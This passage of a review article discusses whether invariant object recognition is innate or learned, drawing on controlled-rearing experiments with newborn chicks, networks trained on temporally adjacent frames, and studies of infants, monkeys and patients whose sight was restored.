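This method, called controlled rearing, depends on imprinting, in which a chick becomes attached to an object it sees soon after hatching and tries to stay close to it. If two objects appear at opposite ends of a chamber, researchers can tell which one the chick recognises by where it spends its time, without having to train it.

Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, put 35 chicks in separate chambers with a computer screen at each end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a computer-drawn shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. The chicks were fed grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of similar size and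 colour. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object.

*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79 per cent with the familiar views and 69 per cent with the new ones, where chance was 50 per cent. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 87 per cent of the chicks individually did better than chance. The unfamiliar object appeared from the same angles at which the chick had seen its own object, so a chick that compared the pictures pixel by pixel would have gone to the wrong screen on most trials.

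These chicks therefore showed online invariance to depth rotation after a week of seeing one object from a narrow range of views. But the test offered only one wrong choice, so a chick could succeed by recognising a single distinctive part that stays visible from most directions.

### Three pictures, and drawings without surfaces

Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, gave chicks much less visual input than Wood's earlier study, which had shown them 72 pictures in smooth succession. Ten chicks spent their first week seeing only three pictures of an object, one from the front and one turned 15 degrees to each side, with an abrupt change of picture every second. The tests showed the object turned by up to 60 degrees sideways and up to 60 degrees up or down.

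The chicks were right on 59 per cent of trials. Six of the ten beat chance, or five if only new views are counted. All ten stayed near their object when the other screen was blank, so even the chicks that failed had imprinted on it. Scores did not rise during the test week, which suggests that the successful chicks had not learned the new views from the tests. A program that compared pixels would have picked the right object for only 20 per cent of the viewpoint ranges, and a model of early visual cortex for 28 per cent.

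The chicks' accuracy did not fall as the angle grew, whereas people's usually does. The chicks were less accurate when less of the object was visible, which fits the idea that they relied on particular parts.

The chicks saw more than three fixed images, because each picture appeared to grow, shrink, shift and slant as a chick walked about its chamber. However, walking past a flat screen cannot reveal a side of the object that the picture leaves out, so for rotation in depth the chicks had only the three pictured views. They did significantly worse than the chicks in the 2013 experiment, but the two experiments differed in the number of pictures, the range of views and the smoothness of the motion, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

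Extensive experience can also fail to produce recognition. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024), all eleven chicks raised with a realistic object recognised it across views. Of twelve chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object, only four performed above chance, despite more than 100 hours of exposure. When the drawn object turned through a full circle, one chick in ten succeeded.

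The chicks had also formed weaker attachments to the drawings, which would lower their scores regardless of what they recognised. A third experiment controlled for this with flat red shapes, filled in for some chicks and outlined for others. Both groups became equally attached, but the outline group still did not prefer familiar shapes to new ones. These shapes did not rotate in depth, so the difficulty seems to affect recognition in general and not just invariance. Wood and Wood also point out that a chick without a preference may see the difference between two objects but treat them as the same kind of thing.

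Even so, the result is a problem for one nativist theory, Biederman's, in which recognition relies on edges. Line drawings consist almost entirely of edges, so if chicks hatched with the ability to extract simple volumes from them, drawings should have served them quite well. Adult pigeons can recognise line drawings of objects turned in depth, but they have seen real objects for months or years.

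### Slow and smooth motion

The way an object moves also affects what chicks learn about it. In *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, Wood (2016) found that recognition developed when the object changed smoothly over time and was impaired when the changes were not smooth. Wood and Wood similarly report that when an object moved too quickly, chicks' memory of it became distorted in the direction of motion and did not extend to new viewpoints.

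They also cite an experiment in which rats grew up watching films of natural scenes with the frames scrambled. Each frame still looked natural, but the scenes no longer changed gradually. The rats developed fewer complex cells in the primary visual cortex. These cells tolerate small shifts and might do the pooling in Anselmi and colleagues' theory. So in a mammal too, at least one early kind of tolerance depends partly on the order in which images appear.

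Most of the chick results come from Justin Wood's laboratory, so independent tests are valuable. An earlier report found that chicks with equal exposure to slow and fast objects preferred the slow ones. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, found no preference when the object was a rotating cube, and a strong preference for the faster object when the shapes were more complex. Lemaire was not testing recognition from new viewpoints, so this does not contradict the finding about them. But these experiments all measure recognition by preference, so a preference for certain speeds could distort the scores whenever speed varies.

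### Learning from temporal closeness

Smooth motion could matter because it indicates which images belong together. Two views that reach the eye within a fraction of a second of each other usually come from the same object, so a system can learn to respond similarly to them without labels. It then becomes more tolerant of whatever changed between the views.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained networks this way:

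1. The program takes three successive frames of a film recorded at ten frames a second, which covers about 300 milliseconds. Neurons go on firing for roughly that long after an image appears.
2. The network turns every frame in the batch into a list of numbers.
3. The program measures how similar the first frame's list is to each of the others.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the first frame becomes more similar to the next two and less similar to the rest.

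If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities to the next two frames, the loss is

−log[(e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(s/τ)],

where the sum covers all the other frames in the batch and τ is a constant, here 0.5. Suppose there are only four other frames. If all four similarities are 0.5, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the two neighbours rise to 0.9 and the others fall to 0.1, the fraction is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18.

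The chick's object turned about 2 degrees between frames, so each comparison links views no more than 4 degrees apart. Views further apart are linked through the views between them. These linked views provide something like the sequence of transformed templates that Anselmi and colleagues' theory requires, even for depth rotation. They also provide the matched pairs that Biscione and Bowers had to supply for their same/different network.

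There are two limits to what this can explain. First, in a chamber with one object, many of the frames that the loss pushes apart show that same object at different times, so the network probably learns an orderly map of views rather than just a single response to the object. Consistent with this, Pandey and colleagues found that the features varied systematically with both identity and viewing position. Second, motion can only link views that the animal has seen. Wood's chicks saw 60 degrees of rotation and then recognised views outside that range, so some of what they learned, or were born with, must apply to views they had not seen.

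### Networks trained on a chick's-eye view

To give networks the same visual experience as the chicks, Pandey and colleagues copied the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual chick would see as it moved around. They trained vision transformers on 80,000 of these pictures for each rearing condition. They then froze the weights, trained a linear readout to tell the two objects apart using labelled pictures from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. All four sizes of transformer did as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest scored lower than the rest. A convolutional network trained with the same loss scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the transformers.

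The readout had a large advantage, since it was trained on labelled pictures of both objects from nearly every side, while a chick had seen one object from one side. Transformers still matched the chicks when the readout was trained on a single range of views, but this training also included labelled pictures of both objects.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) show how much difference this makes by giving the same test to convolutional networks before and after training. In this table, "altered copies" means the contrastive objective that matches augmented versions of a picture.

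| Convolutional network | Training signal | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Temporal closeness | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | Altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | Altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network scored 76.1 per cent with random weights, higher than the chicks' 69 per cent on new views. The two scores measure different things, but if a network with random weights can pass a test with the help of labels, passing it is weak evidence that training produced the invariance. The 4-layer network is better evidence of learning, because it started near chance and gained almost 25 points from timing alone.

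In the same study, the researchers also trained networks on footage from head-mounted cameras that adults had worn during everyday activities. These networks did about as well as those trained in the virtual chamber, although they had presumably never seen either of the chicks' objects before the test. Their tolerance must therefore have come from general visual features, together with what the readout learned about the two objects.

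In a test without labels, Pandey and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures of the imprinted object from the network's features, then checked whether it reconstructed that object better than the unfamiliar one. It did for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers. These differences were statistically clear over thousands of pictures, but they do not show how often a network would choose correctly on a single trial. The networks' scores also rose and fell across the 12 viewpoint ranges in much the same pattern as the chicks' scores, and it is harder to attribute this similarity solely to an easy test.

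### How much a chick sees in a week

Researchers often say that networks need far more data than animals. Pandey and colleagues dispute this with a rough estimate. If the brain learns from one image every 100 milliseconds, a chick receives 36,000 images an hour. A chick that sleeps half the time would receive about 430,000 in its first day and 3 million in its first week. At that rate, it would receive 80,000 images in about four hours of life.

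The count leaves out repetition. The transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, more than a chick would receive in a week. Nobody knows whether one image per 100 milliseconds is the right unit, since successive images of a slowly rocking object are nearly identical. The comparison does show that a single object can provide a great many views, so seeing only one object does not necessarily mean having little data.

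### Networks that have to choose where to go

A chick has to find the object, become attached to it and walk towards it, without the help of a readout. Pak and colleagues built virtual chicks that learned to move as well as see, with a small convolutional network for vision and a built-in reward for encountering novel inputs. Only 5 per cent of the virtual chicks developed view-invariant recognition, compared with 87 per cent of the real ones. Another 21 per cent of the virtual chicks preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the picture they had grown up with. Only 37 per cent imprinted at all, so many of them failed before recognition.

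Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, removed that problem by rewarding the virtual chicks for keeping the object large in view. Nearly all of them then imprinted. But they grew up with an object on a single patterned background, and none learned to recognise it on new backgrounds and from new viewpoints, whereas the real chicks did.

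The virtual chicks did no better with larger networks, ten times as much training, feedback connections, or visual networks such as DINOv2 that had already been trained on large datasets. Some units in these pretrained networks did separate the object from the background, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the virtual chicks had useful features but did not learn which ones to use. This is a serious gap in the case for a general learner. Learning from temporal closeness can produce features from which a labelled readout can recover identity, but the virtual chicks show that such features are not enough to recognise the object unaided.

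### What a chick has before it sees anything

An animal hatched in darkness may already have had visual experience, because before birth or hatching the retina produces waves of spontaneous activity that travel across it and on into the brain. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained transformers on them using temporal closeness.

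The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shape, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three properties, but the untrained transformers had none of them. These properties would give a newborn a starting point that looks innate but is partly learned, though they don't include invariance to viewpoint. The line between innate and learned is blurred here because the animal's own retina generates the training data, presumably under genetic control.

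Other evidence suggests that chicks hatch with some sensitivity to solid shape. Popular Science (2011) reported that an Italian group kept 66 chicks in the dark for their first 24 hours, then offered them a drawing of a cube and a drawing of an impossible cube, whose front and back corners overlapped. Most chose the possible cube. This bears on depth rotation because a system that interprets a picture as a solid could in principle work out something about the solid's other sides. However, the chicks only had to prefer one picture, not recognise anything from a new angle.

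### Human infants

Researchers cannot limit a baby's visual experience to one object, so infant studies measure what babies can do at a certain age without controlling what they have seen before. Researchers usually show a baby one thing until the baby loses interest, then test whether the baby looks longer at something else.

Size constancy appears very early. Slater, Mattock and Brown (1990) showed newborns a cube at several distances. The babies then looked longer at a cube of a different size, even though the two cubes were at distances that made their images on the eye the same size. Day and McKenzie (1981) found similar sensitivity to an object's real size in four-month-olds who watched objects approach and recede. Newborns have had so little time to learn that their success is the best human evidence for some built-in ability, at least for size.

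Quinn and Liben (2008) tested in-plane rotation by showing babies of three to four months the figure 1, or its mirror image, at seven different angles. The babies then saw the same figure at a new angle beside its mirror image. Boys looked longer at the mirror image, as if it were new, while girls looked equally at both. Researchers often cite such results as evidence of mental rotation. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) proposes that a child could succeed at such tasks without mental rotation, using view-invariant representations learned from views seen close together in time.

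Motion seems important for recognising objects rotated in depth. Kellman (1984) found that four-month-olds could recognise an object turning about a new axis if they had already watched it turn, but not if they had seen only a series of still views. Garimella and colleagues cite further evidence that young infants use motion to work out solid shape. Kraebel and Gerhardstein (2006) studied viewpoint in three-month-olds with an operant procedure, which relies on babies repeating an action that has produced a reward.

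Three months is late to test whether an ability is innate, because infants have already had a lot of visual experience. By the same rough count as for the chicks, a three-month-old has received nearly 40 million images, including views of faces, hands and bottles turning and approaching. Success at that age shows that the ability does not need language or years of practice, but infants could still have learned it. Failure would not settle the question either, because an innate ability can take months to mature, and a newborn's eyesight is poor.

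### Changing what adults see

If the visual system links views that occur close together in time, experimenters should be able to teach it false links. Li and DiCarlo did this with monkeys in 2008. An object appeared a few degrees from where a monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes to it. At one position, the computer swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement, too quickly for the monkey to see the change. At another position, the object stayed the same.

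Within an hour or two, neurons in the inferotemporal cortex that had responded more strongly to the first object than to the second began to lose that preference at the altered position but kept it at the other position. *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (Li and DiCarlo, 2010) extended the method to size by making one object turn into another as it grew or shrank, and the neurons' size tolerance changed in the same way.

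People's recognition can also change in this way. Wallis and Bülthoff (2001) showed people films of a head turning from one side to the other while its face gradually became someone else's. Afterwards, when comparing faces across views, people were more likely to mistake those two faces for the same person than two faces that had not appeared in the same film. The loss in the network experiments would predict this result, which directly concerns rotation in depth. Pandey, Lee and colleagues cite it with other studies as evidence that successive views become linked in memory.

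These experiments establish cause and effect, which most comparisons of people with networks do not. But the monkeys and people were mature and already had invariance before the experiments began. The results show that experience keeps adjusting invariance, perhaps to correct for growth or damage, but they do not show whether experience created it.

### Sight restored late

People who gain sight after years of blindness seem to offer a more direct test. Garimella and colleagues cite evidence that such patients depend on motion when they learn to separate objects from their surroundings and recognise them. Fine and colleagues (2003) studied a man who had lost his sight at three and regained it at 43. He saw a drawing of a wire cube as a square with extra lines, but recognised the cube as soon as it began to turn.

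Poor tolerance of viewpoint changes in patients whose sight is restored by surgery would not show that the ability has to be learned. Visual areas deprived of input can deteriorate or take on other functions, so an ability present at birth may be lost before surgery. Good tolerance soon after surgery would be more informative, provided the patient had been blind from birth and could not recognise the test objects by colour or a single part.

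### Experiments that could separate learning from preparation

These results do not decide between two explanations. Evolution may have prepared the visual system so well that it needs only a little input to start working. This is supported by the chicks' success with three abrupt pictures and by newborns' recognition of a cube across distances. Alternatively, a general learner may build its tolerance from continuous motion, which is supported by the harm done by fast or jerky objects and the ease with which false links alter adult neurons. But a prepared system could also need slow, natural input to develop properly, and a general learner could manage with three pictures if its features were good enough.

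A stronger test would put the two sources of information in conflict from the first day. Chicks could grow up with an object that smoothly changes into another whenever it turns past a certain angle, like the faces in Wallis and Bülthoff's films. Chicks that rely on timing should treat the front of the first object and the side of the second as one thing, whereas chicks prepared to recover solid shape should not link them and should prefer the true side view of the first object, even though they have never seen it.

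Chicks have shown such resistance in another ability, object permanence. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in a virtual world where objects did not persist behind screens. According to a blog post, *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, the chicks kept acting as though hidden objects existed after thousands of examples to the contrary and none in favour. If chicks resisted false rotations as firmly, learning from views that appear close together in time could not be the main source of their invariance.

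If the chicks accepted the false link, that would show that timing can shape a newborn's recognition, but they might still have started with some tolerance. Measuring that tolerance would require a second group raised with a single motionless picture, which gives no examples of depth rotation. Giving untrained networks the same test, without a labelled readout, would show how much tolerance comes from generic features. The results for chicks might not apply to people, because a chick must follow its mother within hours of hatching, while a human baby has months to learn before it can crawl.
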